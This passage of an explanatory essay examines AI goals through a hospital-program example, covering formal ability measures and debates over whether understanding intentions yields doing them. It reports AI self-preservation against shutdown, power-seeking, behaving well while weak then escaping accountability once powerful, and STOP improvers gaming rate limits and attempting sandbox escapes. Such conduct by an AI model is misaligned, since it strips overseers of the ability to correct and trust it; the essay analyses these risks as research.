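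Bostrom was less sure that agents would remove their inconsistencies. An agent that doesn't expect anyone to exploit them loses little by keeping them, and saves the effort of removing them. Removing them also wouldn't settle what the agent ends up wanting. The traveller can end the circularity by dropping any one of the three preferences, and the choice determines which city ranks first.

People often seem content to let their final goals drift, and Bostrom suggests this may be because they don't know exactly what those goals are. Someone who decides to have a child may expect to come to love the child for its own sake, even if they don't yet. A trained system's goals might drift similarly, or change with each instruction it receives.

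A system that cares only about its current task also has no reason to plan beyond it. If somebody asks the hospital program to clear a backlog by Friday, it has no reason to begin a rewrite of itself that will finish on Monday, although it might spend ten minutes writing a better scheduling script. If the program kept its scripts, such improvements could accumulate even though it never planned to become more capable. It would also have little reason to protect its present goals. That would make it easier for the hospital staff to correct, but a long series of rewrites could also leave it with goals that nobody chose.

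## Whether the ability to achieve goals can itself be a terminal goal

A system can improve itself as a means to almost any other goal, so the hospital programmer doesn't have to put "improve your ability to achieve goals" in her blank function. But she could still make it the only goal there. A critic might object that this goal contradicts itself, that it is empty, or that it has a clear meaning but isn't worth wanting. Kruel, who argued that a system needs a definite goal, didn't separate the first two objections when he spoke of goals that are "logically incoherent, or too vague". The distinction matters because adding detail can fix an empty goal but not a contradictory one.

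### Contradiction

The commenter who argued longest with Bensinger in the 2013 thread gave an example of an incoherent goal. "Everything is painted red" and "everything is painted blue" are each coherent goals. A system with the first would paint things red, earn money to hire painters and invent better ways of spreading paint. But the commenter wasn't sure what a system would do if its goal combined the two.

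That depends on how the programmer turns the sentence into scores. Suppose an outcome scores 1 if everything is entirely red and entirely blue, and 0 otherwise. Every possible outcome then scores 0, so the system has no reason to prefer one action to another. If the score is instead the share of things painted red plus the share painted blue, the system will paint everything and be indifferent between the two colours. Another commenter thought a goal should at least be a way of comparing possible events. Only the second score ranks some possible outcomes above others.

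"Improve your ability to achieve goals" doesn't have this problem. A painter who has red paint and buys blue becomes more capable, because they can now paint a fence either colour, even though painting it all red and painting it all blue are incompatible goals.

The goal of getting better at achieving one's goals refers to itself if "goals" includes that goal. Self-reference can lead to contradiction. Suppose a system's only goal is to get worse at achieving its only goal. Any success would count as failure, much as the sentence "this sentence is false" is false if it is true. A goal of getting better is more like "this sentence is true". We can call that sentence either true or false without contradiction, but we have no grounds for choosing.

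### Emptiness

Suppose the system's only goal is to get better at achieving its goals, and it can install either a faster planner or a larger memory. It should choose the one that makes it better at achieving its goals. Since its only goal is to get better, that means the one that will help it make later improvements. Those will help it make still later ones, and so on, without ever reaching a task at which any version of the system could succeed or fail.

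Let v(n) be the value of version n, and suppose a version is valuable only for the next version it can produce:

v(n) = v(n + 1)

Scoring every version at 7 satisfies this rule, and so does scoring every version at 0, so the rule doesn't help the system choose between the planner and the memory. The chain in *self-improvement-executors are not goal-maximizers*, where S2 builds S1 and S1 builds S0, ends in a goal G that S0 accomplishes. Without G, nothing determines what would make any of the three systems good.

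Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, faced the same difficulty when they defined intelligence for machines. They allowed that an agent might be intelligent in some abstract sense without an objective. But its intelligence would then be unobservable and have no practical consequences, so they made goals part of the definition.

The natural reply to the charge that this goal is empty is that the system could aim to be good at achieving goals in general, including goals it doesn't have. People do something like this when they learn to read and drive before they know what job they will do. This aim is enough to accept or reject some changes. If a change raises the chance of success at some goals on a list of possible goals and lowers it at none, it is an improvement however much each goal counts.

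Few changes are like that. A larger memory uses hardware that the planner could have used. And if the list contains every possible goal, it includes the goal of never changing, which any upgrade defeats. The system therefore needs to know how much each goal counts:

ability(x) = Σ w(g) × P(g | x)

Here x is a version of the system, g is a goal, P(g | x) is the probability that x would achieve g if it tried, and w(g) is the weight of that goal. The weights add up to 1.

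Say there are two classes of goals, drawing up staff rotas and answering nurses' requests, and the hospital program succeeds half the time at each. Upgrade A would raise its success with rotas from 0.5 to 0.9. Upgrade B would raise its success with requests from 0.5 to 0.8. It has room for only one. If rotas have weight w, A adds 0.4w to its ability and B adds 0.3(1 − w), so A is better only if

0.4w > 0.3(1 − w), or w > 3/7

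With equal weights, A is better, since one half is more than 3/7. But this result depends on how the programmer sorts the goals into classes. If the programmer counts spoken and written requests as separate classes and gives each of the three classes a third of the weight, w falls to 1/3 and B is better, even though the upgrades are the same.

Each of the formal measures of general ability that researchers have proposed gets its weights from somewhere.

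### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter's formula for the ability to achieve goals across many environments is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence. The agent, π, is a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, sends the agent observations and rewards, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there. The sum covers every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment on a chosen computer, called the reference machine.

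Rewards represent the unspecified goals. For example, an environment that rewards winning at chess represents the goal of winning at chess. Simpler environments get more weight. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so one that takes ten more bits to describe counts 1/1024 as much.

Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. In an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a longer formula fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58. Some economists and statisticians would want another basis for the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

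The formula gives sensible answers in some easy cases. For example, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores lower than a simple program that keeps a table of which action has paid best after each observation, because Deep Blue only plays chess and the simple program can exploit regularities in many environments. No computer can calculate K exactly, so a real system would have to use an approximation.

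The weights also make an agent's score depend almost completely on environments that take 100 bits or fewer to describe, even though almost all environments take more, as *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out. An upgrade that helped only with complicated jobs, such as running a hospital, would hardly change the score.

The choice of reference machine matters even more. Switching machines changes the length of any description by at most a fixed number of bits, and Legg and Hutter expected that number to be small for reasonable machines. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that an unlucky choice can produce weights dominated by an environment in which an agent that departs from a given rule never receives any reward again. An agent that plans with those weights will follow the rule as long as it expects even a modest reward from doing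 so.

Any rule that a computer can follow scores arbitrarily close to the maximum under a suitable choice of weights. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has the highest possible score under its own weights but can score arbitrarily close to the minimum under others. Hutter, who had co-proposed the measure, concluded with Leike that it is "entirely subjective".

Because "always do nothing" is a rule that a computer can follow, a programmer who told a seed AI to maximise Υ could in principle pick a reference machine on which an idle program was already close to perfect. She could insist on a natural machine, perhaps one that an ordinary computer can simulate with a short program, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) observes that she would still have to choose which machine counts as ordinary. Universal intelligence answers the charge that it is empty, because any fixed machine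 gives a definite ranking, but it doesn't give her a reason to adopt one ranking over another.

### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They write the formal version in capitals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, R) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's present state and R is a reward function, which assigns a number to every state. V*(s, R) is the most reward the agent could expect to collect from s onwards, with each later step discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can't affect. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step. E is the average over a distribution of reward functions, which determines the goals and their weights.

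Suppose a robot is in a hall with three rooms leading off it. It can stay in the hall or enter a room, but each door locks permanently behind it. Each of the four places has a random reward between 0 and 1. From the hall, the robot can get the best of the four rewards, which is 4/5 on average, so the hall's POWER is 4/5. In a locked room, it can get only that room's reward, which is 1/2 on average, so the room's POWER is 1/2.

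These figures change with the distribution. If the distribution includes only one reward function, which rewards being in the first room, that room has as much POWER as the hall. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that under one distribution the maximum POWER belongs to a dead end the agent can never leave.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" gets a more general result by starting with any distribution over reward functions and considering every way of swapping the rewards among the states. If one state offers a copy of another state's options plus others, it has more POWER than the other state in at least as many of these rearrangements as it has less. This is why the title can say "tend to" without the paper choosing a distribution. The count treats every rearrangement as equally important, and the paper acknowledges that designers are more likely to write some reward functions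 than others.

POWER also assumes that the agent always makes the best possible choice. An agent can raise its POWER by moving to a better position but not by becoming smarter, which makes POWER an odd target for self-improvement. Turner and colleagues illustrate the problem themselves with a lottery. Some choice of ticket would win the jackpot, but it seems wrong to say that the buyer has the power to win.

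They fix this with a second version of POWER, in which the agent follows the best plan it knows. In one example, the agent can finish in any of five states, but two of them are almost impossible to find. With random rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that acts blindly has a POWER of 1/2. Its POWER rises to 3/4 once it knows how to reach three of the states, and to 5/6 once it knows how to reach all five, though nothing outside the agent has changed. This version comes closest to what "improve your ability to achieve goals" seems to mean, but somebody still has to supply the reward distribution.

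### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced a measure in 2005 that leaves goals out altogether. They called it empowerment, and *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes its purpose as giving an agent a motivation of its own that could lead on to more complex behaviour. The formula is

Emp(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

A is the agent's sequence of actions over a chosen number of steps, and S′ is what its sensors register at the end. I is the mutual information between them, meaning how many bits one learns about S′ by learning A. The maximum is over all the probabilities the agent could assign to its possible action sequences. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains that empowerment is zero if the actions make no difference, and log₂ N bits if the agent can bring about any of N distinguishable states. The robot in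 the hall has two bits of empowerment because it can be in any of four places one step later, while in a locked room it has none.

Empowerment uses distinguishable results in place of goals, and the agent's sensors determine which results are distinguishable. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) gives the example of a robot that can push a box but can't detect where the box is, so pushing it adds nothing to the robot's empowerment. The equations in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) include a term that selects which parts of the future state the agent seeks to control.

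Suppose the hospital program can control either which of four drugs a patient receives or which of eight colours a status light shows. Controlling the drugs gives it two bits of empowerment and controlling the light gives it three, so a program that maximises empowerment would choose the light. If its camera could distinguish only two of the colours, the light would give it one bit and it would choose the drugs.

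Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove as a general result that an assistant maximising a person's empowerment can prefer an interface that offers wide influence over irrelevant details to one that would let the person attain every goal they might hold. They compare empowerment with two other scores. One measures how likely the person would be to attain each goal on a list of candidates if they pursued it, and the other measures how much the person's behaviour reveals about their goal. In randomly generated environments the three scores were correlated, but they agreed on the best state only about half the time, so two programmers who both set out to maximise ability could easily build machines that do different things.

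### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built a program that they scored on its ability to improve solutions to other problems. The program, an "improver", takes a piece of code and asks a language model for better versions of it. Its score is

û(I) = (1/|D|) × Σ u(I(u, s, L))

I is the improver, L is the language model, and D is a list of |D| tasks. Each task consists of a starting solution s and a function u that scores solutions. I(u, s, L) is the solution the improver returns, so û is the average score of these solutions. The researchers chose the tasks, and every entry on the list has equal weight.

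The original improver asked the model for several candidates and kept the one with the highest score. The researchers gave it its own code to improve, with û as the scoring function. They then ran each new improver on itself in the same way, for a fixed number of rounds. The self-reference isn't a problem because û is always ultimately based on the tasks.

The main task used strings of ten 0s and 1s, each labelled by whether certain hidden positions contained an odd number of 1s. Some of the labels were wrong, and the solution had to predict the labels of new strings. Average accuracy on fresh examples rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement when the language model was OpenAI's GPT-4, but fell when it was the weaker GPT-3.5. Only 3 of the 25 GPT-3.5 runs improved by 3% or more.

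One of the better GPT-4 improvers also beat the original on five tasks that were not used to develop it. On a logic problem it scored 75.1%, compared with 21.2% for the original. On a problem about assigning facilities to locations it scored 22.1%, compared with 20.6%, so the improvement would have been of little use to someone who cared only about assigning facilities.

Because the language model never changed, Zelikman and colleagues didn't claim full recursive self-improvement. The method needs tasks that a program can score quickly, since each round involves a great many attempts. They also warn that an improver that is better at the tasks isn't necessarily better at improving itself, so a round can make things worse.

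The scores were reliable only if the code that computed them was. In an early version, an improver returned its predictions in an array of the wrong shape, and the scoring code reported an accuracy of over 1000%. When the researchers didn't strictly enforce the limits on how often an improver could call the model, improvers that ignored the limits scored better and were selected. The researchers also asked GPT-4 for 10,000 rewrites of the original improver and found that 0.42% appeared to run code outside the sandbox, a restricted environment for testing it, compared with 0.12% for GPT-3.5. Adding a warning didn't reduce either rate.

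STOP is now a historical example. Later systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite whole coding agents instead of a short search program. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates a version by how well its descendants perform, since an agent that does tasks well may not be good at improving itself. People still choose the tasks used to score these systems.

### What an agent with this goal would do

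If the programmer picks one of these measures, chooses the weights and makes it the system's terminal goal, the goal is well defined, but she may not like what the system does. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to that measure, explains that an empowerment-driven agent calculates the effects it could have on the world but doesn't have to bring any of them about.

If the robot in the hall had the goal of keeping its POWER as high as possible, it would stay there forever, because going through any door would reduce its POWER from 4/5 to 1/2. If it had an ordinary goal, with random rewards for the four places, there would be a three in four chance that one of the rooms was best, in which case it would go in. The hospital program would likewise leave the last dose of a drug in the cupboard unless treating a patient opened up other options, because giving the dose to one patient removes the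 option of giving it to another.

An ordinary agent that benefits from having options doesn't always maximise them. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent can move to a state with a POWER of 3/4 or one with 2/3. With random rewards, moving to the lower-POWER state has a two in three chance of being the best choice. The higher-POWER state offers an extra destination, but going through it is a detour for an agent that wants to go anywhere else. An agent with POWER as its terminal goal would always choose the higher-POWER state.

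Such an agent might run the hospital, and run it very well, because the work taught it something or paid for more computers. Once it had nothing left to learn from the work and a better source of income, it would have no reason to keep treating patients.

A system with the goal of maximising Υ should install the program with the highest universal intelligence it can find. Such a program pursues reward in whatever environment it is in, and it doesn't need to have maximising its own Υ as a goal. So the original goal would apparently disappear as soon as the system succeeded, and what happened next would depend on what its environment rewarded.

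STOP avoids these problems because people end the process after a set number of rounds and then decide how to use the result. The same approach might not work for the hospital programmer if she let her system improve for a year and then put it to work. Routine work would take time away from improving, and being switched off would end the system's ability to achieve anything. Under most weightings, a capable system with this goal would have a reason to resist both.

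Turner and colleagues show that in environments where shutdown is permanent, most reward functions make it optimal over the long run to avoid being shut down. They conjecture that optimal agents that care about the distant future would also tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They caution that their theorems cover optimal behavior in finite, fully observable environments, and don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. But an agent with an ordinary goal has reason to gain power only while it helps achieve that goal. An agent with power as its terminal goal would have no such limit, and people would be competing with it for whatever it could use.

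A small terminal weight on ability would do less damage. The paperclip machine whose upgrades each had a 70% chance of preserving its goal did best with two of them. If its makers added a bonus worth one box for each upgrade, it would install three. With a bonus worth eight boxes, it would install all five and make no paperclips. The bonus changes the machine's choice only when an upgrade wouldn't otherwise be worthwhile.

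Such a bonus is easiest to justify in a system that rarely receives a reward and so has little to learn from. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) proposes empowerment for this case. Seeking control could lead the system to situations where it learns what earns reward. The system's makers would then value the bonus as a means and could remove it once the system had learned enough.

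The system could instead maximise people's ability rather than its own. Turner and colleagues cite experiments in which agents that maximised a human's empowerment were helpful, while agents that minimised it behaved as adversaries. Maximising people's ability seems a better goal for the hospital, but the weights matter just as much, because a program could raise a nurse's empowerment by giving her control of the eight-colour light. Rewarding the program when it could tell from events which drug she had wanted wouldn't be enough either. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that such a measure can't distinguish a working set of buttons from one in which every button delivers the wrong drug. They regard the chance of attaining each goal as the only one of their three measures that offers positive guarantees, but they don't claim it is a safe objective by itself. An assistant that maximises it may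 be able to manipulate which goals are on the list.

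## The case that getting things right includes getting human intentions right

The last candidate for the hospital programmer's blank function is "get things right". A commenter in the 2013 thread proposed much the same goal for any self-improving AI. The commenter wrote that such an AI needs a goal, and that either self-improvement alone or "getting things right in general" would work. The commenter thought the general goal would be much safer because it would include getting our intentions right.

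The proposal came out of an argument about autocorrect. Kruel asked how a seed AI could make itself superhumanly powerful if it didn't care about avoiding mistakes like a phone replacing an innocent word with an obscene one. Bensinger replied that this is a mistake only to someone who values human intentions. The commenter answered that someone who values being right in general would also see it as a mistake.

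The reasoning behind the proposal has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A system can't become powerful unless it cares about accuracy in everything it does.
2. What its makers meant is one of the things it can get right or wrong.
3. A general concern for accuracy covers all such things unless somebody makes an exception.
4. So a powerful system will aim to get its makers' intentions right, unless somebody has made an exception for them.

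Kruel gave a reason to think accuracy has to matter to a powerful system. To overpower humanity, an AI would need true beliefs about the world and plans that nobody discovered in time. He asked why, if its makers could get it to care about those, it would be harder to get it to care about understanding and doing what humans mean. There are also facts about what people intend. If a nurse asks the hospital program to give bed four "the usual", she has a particular drug in mind, and the program can be wrong about which one, just as it can be wrong about how much of it the pharmacy has.

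One reply to the proposal was that having accurate beliefs is completely different from acting on them in a particular way. "Getting the nurse's intention right" could mean working out which drug she meant or delivering that drug. Any program that takes requests from nurses has to be good at working out what they mean, but the argument depends on the program also aiming to deliver the drug. That extra step is easy to miss because the phrase covers both.

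Another commenter thought software could correct itself if it contained a correct implementation of "correctness" and the part containing it controlled the rest of the program. Like Bensinger, this commenter expected better performance to be easier to specify than moral improvement.

The idea came up again in 2015, when a reader commenting on Loosemore's reposted paper asked why an AI with a drive to seek the truth, which it would probably have, wouldn't come to care about actual benevolence. Such a drive might well lead the AI to learn what people mean by benevolence. But it would equally lead the AI to learn what they mean by cruelty, and nobody expects that to make it cruel.

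### The dopamine drip

Loosemore offers a reason to think that a concern for accuracy would govern an AI's actions as well as its beliefs. He criticises Marcus's example of a pleasure-maximising computer that puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Muehlhauser imagined a similar machine that rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore finds it odd that a machine could be intelligent enough to be unstoppable and still believe that benevolence might involve forcing people into something violently against their will. He observes that most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed the jars.

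The AI researcher Bill Hibbard objected in 2006 to a similar story of Yudkowsky's. In it, programmers train a neural network to recognise smiling faces and build it into an AI as the measure of success. Once the AI is powerful enough, it covers the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard argued that an AI able to control the galaxy would be able to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

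Loosemore thinks these stories depend on an assumption he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. An AI that follows the Doctrine may attach a probability to a conclusion, but once it has reached the conclusion, it can't consider that its reasoning may have been wrong, whatever evidence it meets. If the programmers tell it that the drip is plainly the result of a design error, it has to answer that it doesn't care.

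Loosemore argues that an intelligent machine couldn't accept this doctrine because it would know its own limits. Many of its abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, so it can't be sure that it has found a true instance of one. New information can overturn its beliefs, and its probabilities can be wrong. Engineers may be revising its reasoning engine, with unexpected effects on long chains of reasoning. Its resources are limited, so it has to cut searches short, and its conclusion may depend on where it stopped. The machine would therefore know that it was fallible but be designed to act as if it weren't, which Loosemore considers incoherent. He adds that this objection doesn't assume the machine shares any human values.

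In the longer version of the essay, Loosemore argues that an AI that ignores overwhelming evidence of a mistake when it plans the drip has probably ignored such evidence throughout its development. He doubts that such a machine could ever have become superintelligent.

This argument works well against a machine that has made a factual mistake. Suppose an AI has the goal of making people happy, as people ordinarily understand happiness, and is 95% sure that the drip would make them happy. Nearly everyone on Earth then objects. If such objections are fifty times more likely when the conclusion is wrong than when it is right, the AI's confidence should fall to about 28%. An AI that stayed at 95% would be bad at using evidence, and probably bad at physics and programming too.

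But suppose the programmers wrote a function that scores dopamine levels. The AI can learn from the objections that its programmers meant something else, and it may fully believe this. It still has just as much reason to expect that the drip will raise dopamine levels. It can also doubt its calculations, test the pumps and revise its estimates, so it isn't treating itself as infallible. It can go ahead with the drip because the objections have no bearing on its goal, which is roughly Bensinger's reply to Loosemore.

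To show that people take the Doctrine seriously, Loosemore cites a passage in which Muehlhauser and Louie Helm describe a "Golem Genie" that recognises only precise specifications of rules and values. He reads the genie's literalness as a statement of the Doctrine. However, a genie could follow its instructions to the letter and still be unsure about everything else.

### Asking the programmers

Loosemore thinks designers could prevent the drip with "checking code", a part of the program that compares the AI's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called such a check an extremely good idea, but warned that an AI told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might do so more fully by rewiring their brains than by changing the code. Loosemore asks why an AI that has to consult its programmers before acting would rewire them without asking permission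 first. He thinks Yudkowsky has assumed that efficiency outranks everything else, when designers could give it a low priority.

Loosemore and Yudkowsky seem to have different designs in mind. Loosemore's check is a rule about what the AI must do before it acts, and rewiring the programmers without asking would break that rule. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI's goal is to raise a score for how satisfied the programmers are, and any way of raising it counts. Such an AI could rewire its programmers even if it didn't value efficiency, because rewired programmers would be more satisfied.

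In the 2013 thread, Loosemore said that the check was part of the AI's original goal, so the AI would want to carry it out as much as anything else. Such an AI might well not put people on the drip, but its designers would have had to include human approval in the goal. So the example doesn't support the idea that an AI with only a general goal of being right would respect its designers' intentions.

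### Many weak constraints

Loosemore blames the drip on a type of design he calls Canonical Logical AI. A system of this type stores its knowledge and goals as statements built from elements with clear meanings, and it chooses actions by expected utility. One badly written goal statement can then determine everything the system does.

He calls his alternative "swarm relaxation". Its basic elements needn't stand for anything specific. Many weak constraints connect them, and the elements keep changing their states to satisfy as many constraints as possible. The system's goals would come from the same process, so a mistake in one statement couldn't control its behaviour.

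The nurse's request shows why this might help. "The usual" for bed four suggests the drug that the patient there had yesterday. But a new patient arrived in bed four this morning, his notes mention an allergy, and the nurse has spent the week caring for a man who just moved to bed nine. No single fact is decisive, but a system that weighed them together would probably suspect that she meant bed nine, and ask her. A plan to put the whole ward on dopamine would contradict nearly everything the system had learned about hospitals.

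Loosemore points out that nobody has built a canonical system with human-level general intelligence. He acknowledges that nobody has built an artificial swarm relaxation system at that level either, but about seven billion natural ones already exist, namely people. He expects that a canonical system approaching human level would notice the contradiction in its design and recommend its own conversion to swarm relaxation to avoid becoming unstable, without any concern for human values. Engineers already add sanity checks to their systems, and he sees swarm relaxation as a design that relies entirely on such checks.

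A system like this would probably be good at understanding people, as large language models, which also spread meaning across many elements, later turned out to be. But the context will push it towards doing what nurses want only if some of the constraints favour that. A con artist also uses context to work out what people mean. Seven billion people are not a reassuring precedent either, since Bensinger thought a random human who acquired immense power would probably cause a catastrophe. The prediction that a canonical system would convert itself also depends on the Doctrine, because a system that already doubts its own conclusions has no such contradiction to remove.

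### The tests it would have failed

Sotala restates Loosemore's argument without relying on the Doctrine. He imagines a programmer who trains an AI on increasingly difficult tasks. The AI puts a red block on a green one, turns off the lights, writes a sonnet, explains that "a spring day" wouldn't scan in the first line, and recognises that the programmer is testing its intelligence. To do all this, it needs to know a lot about what the programmer intends. An AI that answered a request for human happiness with dopamine drips would be discarding so much of this knowledge that it would have failed far simpler tests. Loosemore had told Sotala that such an AI would be more likely to write a sonnet when the programmer asked it to move a block.

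A commenter in the 2013 thread made a similar point using the example of an AI asked to knit a sweater. Someone who asks for a sweater wants one they can wear. An AI that saved yarn by knitting the smallest possible sweater would barely be fit for clerical work, and its makers would scrap it long before it became superintelligent. AI makers would also train their systems from the start to ask for clarification when a request was vague. Another commenter replied that the AI might only learn to avoid whatever made people type "Bad AI!". It would have to ask people what they wanted while it was weak, but it could stop them from typing once it became powerful.

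Sotala agrees that no short sentence captures human happiness, but argues that the same is true of most concepts, which an AI also has to learn. He was impressed that learning algorithms with fairly simple tasks, such as judging whether English sentences are valid, had learned to represent many regularities in the world as a side effect. This led him to separate two claims that he thinks Muehlhauser and Helm had treated as one. The Indifference Thesis is that an AI can be dangerous without being hostile, if it doesn't care about some of the things we care about. The Difficulty Thesis is that getting an AI to care about human values in the right way is so hard that even careful engineers may fail. He thinks their examples support the Indifference Thesis but not the Difficulty Thesis, because an AI that took its instructions so literally would have failed its tests.

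Sotala still defends a weaker claim, that human values are harder to learn and internalise than most other concepts. He once spoke with someone high on the psychopathy spectrum who had believed until quite late in life that people cry deliberately, to get sympathy. This person first realised that the pain was real when a partner was crying in their arms. Until then, this person had been socially successful, and even charismatic, despite having a mistaken theory of why other people behaved as they did.

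He also suggests that many people behave well partly because others hold them to account. An AI might likewise learn what to do and say while it is weak, then stop once it is powerful. Its needs would also differ from ours, so its values could move away from ours even if they started out similar. For example, people who enjoy meat have a reason to resist some ideas about animal rights, but an AI doesn't eat and wouldn't share that reason.

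The tests can therefore reveal that a machine doesn't understand its instructions, but they are much weaker evidence about why a machine follows them. One hospital program might deliver the right drug because the nurse wants it, and another because the hospital switches off programs that annoy nurses. Both would pass every test until the hospital could no longer switch off the second program.

### Kruel's ten steps

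Kruel set out his own version of the argument in ten steps, beginning with the claim that a seed AI has to hit a very small target to reach superhuman intelligence. He argued that designed systems don't behave intelligently by accident. The mathematics program Mathematica, for example, won't prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, unless someone programs it to. An AI will therefore outsmart humans only if humans intend it to and succeed in building that ability. Intelligence is useful because it lets a system hit small targets in large, unstructured spaces, and taking over the world would require hitting many of them.

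Kruel then argued that humans will design almost all the AIs we should expect in the near future, so an AI's task will very likely come from humans. He also thought it easier to build an AI that applies its intelligence to everything than one that applies it selectively. An AI capable of taking over the world would therefore very likely understand what its makers wanted, unless they had meant to confuse it. He concluded that almost all dangerous AIs designed by humans will be ones that malicious people made dangerous on purpose.

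The step about selective intelligence supports the premise that a concern for accuracy covers intentions unless somebody makes an exception. Kruel considered the ability to get an exact meaning from a vague instruction a significant part of general intelligence. A compiler needs very precise input, while Siri and IBM's Watson could already handle a wide range of ordinary language. To misread its task, an advanced AI would have to suspend this ability only when interpreting that task. Its makers would then have to do extra work to give it another way of learning the task, because without one it would face an infinite set of possible actions and never get started.

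But a utility function already lets an AI choose among its possible actions, even if the function poorly matches what the AI's makers wanted. Nobody has to suspend the AI's ability to understand its makers for this to happen. The final step also assumes that an AI that understands its makers' wishes will act on them. Kruel accepted that his conclusion wouldn't follow if the AI didn't care to learn what its makers wanted, but he thought there were good reasons to expect an AI made by humans to care.

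One of his reasons, illustrated by his self-driving car example, was that makers were unlikely to fail at only one thing. He also imagined a robot that attends university and tries to kill a student blocking its way to class. He argued that it is no harder for a robot to avoid strangling students than to take the stairs instead of jumping from the fourth floor. However, almost any goal gives the robot a reason not to jump, since a broken robot achieves very little, while only some goals give it a reason to spare the student.

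Software can also get better at its measured task while failing at the intended one. A commenter described writing an image converter with an evolutionary algorithm, which makes many variations of a program and keeps the best. Performance improved by a third, but the new program ignored one of the colour channels.

Kruel also argued that present software is better than earlier software at understanding and doing what people mean, and that later generations will be better still. He asked his opponents at what point software would become superhumanly good at understanding what people mean, yet catastrophically worse than all its predecessors at doing it.

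Some commenters denied that there was such a trend, because no existing program cared what its users wanted. Kruel answered that if he wants a list of Fibonacci numbers and a program prints one, it has done what he wants. Another commenter thought that danger depended on power as well as understanding, and argued that a very stupid adult is more dangerous than a very intelligent child because adults can drive. Someone else expected the market to select agents that at least act as if they care.

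Market selection would explain much of Kruel's trend. Software has become better at doing what people mean partly because people notice when it doesn't, and then fix it or stop using it. This works only while people can notice the failures, so the trend might end once a system does work that nobody can check, or learns to influence the people who check it.

Kruel expected people to notice trouble before an AI was clever enough to hide it. He guessed that his opponents would answer his question by assuming a sudden jump from narrow software to a seed AI that quickly became superhumanly powerful, but he didn't believe such a jump was possible. His optimism therefore depends heavily on progress being gradual enough for people to correct each generation before they build the next.

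### Reasoning about goals

Some philosophers have argued that a sufficiently intelligent system would examine its goals as well as its beliefs. Steve Petersen (2017), in *Superintelligence as Superethical*, starts from Bostrom's worry that human-friendly goals are too abstract to program in advance with confidence. Petersen argues that a superintelligence that has to learn complex final goals instead must in effect reason about what its goals are. It would also see especially clearly that no sharp line separates one agent's goals from another's. Its reasoning about its own goals could therefore be ethical reasoning.

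If the hospital program can copy and rewrite itself, it has to decide how much the aims of its later versions matter, and it may find no principled reason to count those aims and ignore the nurses'. But Petersen's argument applies only to systems that have to learn their final goals, and a paperclip maximizer with an exact definition of a paperclip doesn't have to. A goal can also distinguish sharply between the AI and other agents, as when Salib's AI values only the paperclips that it makes.

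In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the usual case for existential risk from AI relies on two different notions of intelligence. The claim that AI will outgrow human control requires general intelligence, which in humans includes the ability to reflect on goals. The orthogonality thesis requires only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. They argue that we can't assume an AI intelligent enough to escape our control will pursue whatever goal it has without questioning it. They still think purely instrumental AI could do serious damage if people design or use it badly.

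Olle Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that the usual argument still holds. An AI can reflect on its goal without being disposed to give it up. A paperclip maximizer might understand every objection to making paperclips and still preserve its goal, as Omohundro expected.

Häggström's reply is most convincing for an agent with one fixed utility function. People usually question a goal because it conflicts with something else they care about, as when an ambitious doctor realises that she hardly sees her children. An AI with several conflicting goals might similarly revise some of them. Whether these revisions brought it closer to what its makers intended would depend on which goals it started with and how much weight it gave them.

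## The case that knowing what people want is no motive to do it

Bensinger's 2013 post begins with someone who asks a superintelligence to fulfil their values and ends up in a heap of ashes. Bensinger's explanation is that the machine, which nobody had built to be cruel, understood the wish and was able to grant it but didn't care about doing so.

He agreed with Loosemore and Kruel that a superintelligence would understand people, probably better than they understand themselves. It might even know that its programmers would wish they had written it differently if they could see what it was about to do. But this knowledge would be just another belief about the world, and an agent uses its beliefs to serve its own goal. A program whose goal is to keep the hospital car park full could use what it knows about nurses' wants to give them a reason to drive in on their days off.

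### The seed comes first

Bensinger thought that people who propose simply telling an AI to do what its programmers mean are confusing the superintelligence with the seed AI it grows from. The superintelligence would understand the instruction, but the programmers have to write it into the seed, which might not. They also have to write it before they fully understand human values. Because of goal preservation, what they write would still guide the system long after it had learned what they should have written.

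The hospital programmer could try to postpone the problem by writing "once you understand what the staff want, make that your goal". But the seed needs a test for what the staff want. Suppose she tells it to adopt whichever goal would earn the most thanks. Even if the program later understands that thanks are only a rough sign of good service, it will still adopt the goal that earns the most thanks. For example, it might require staff to thank it before it unlocks the drug cupboard.

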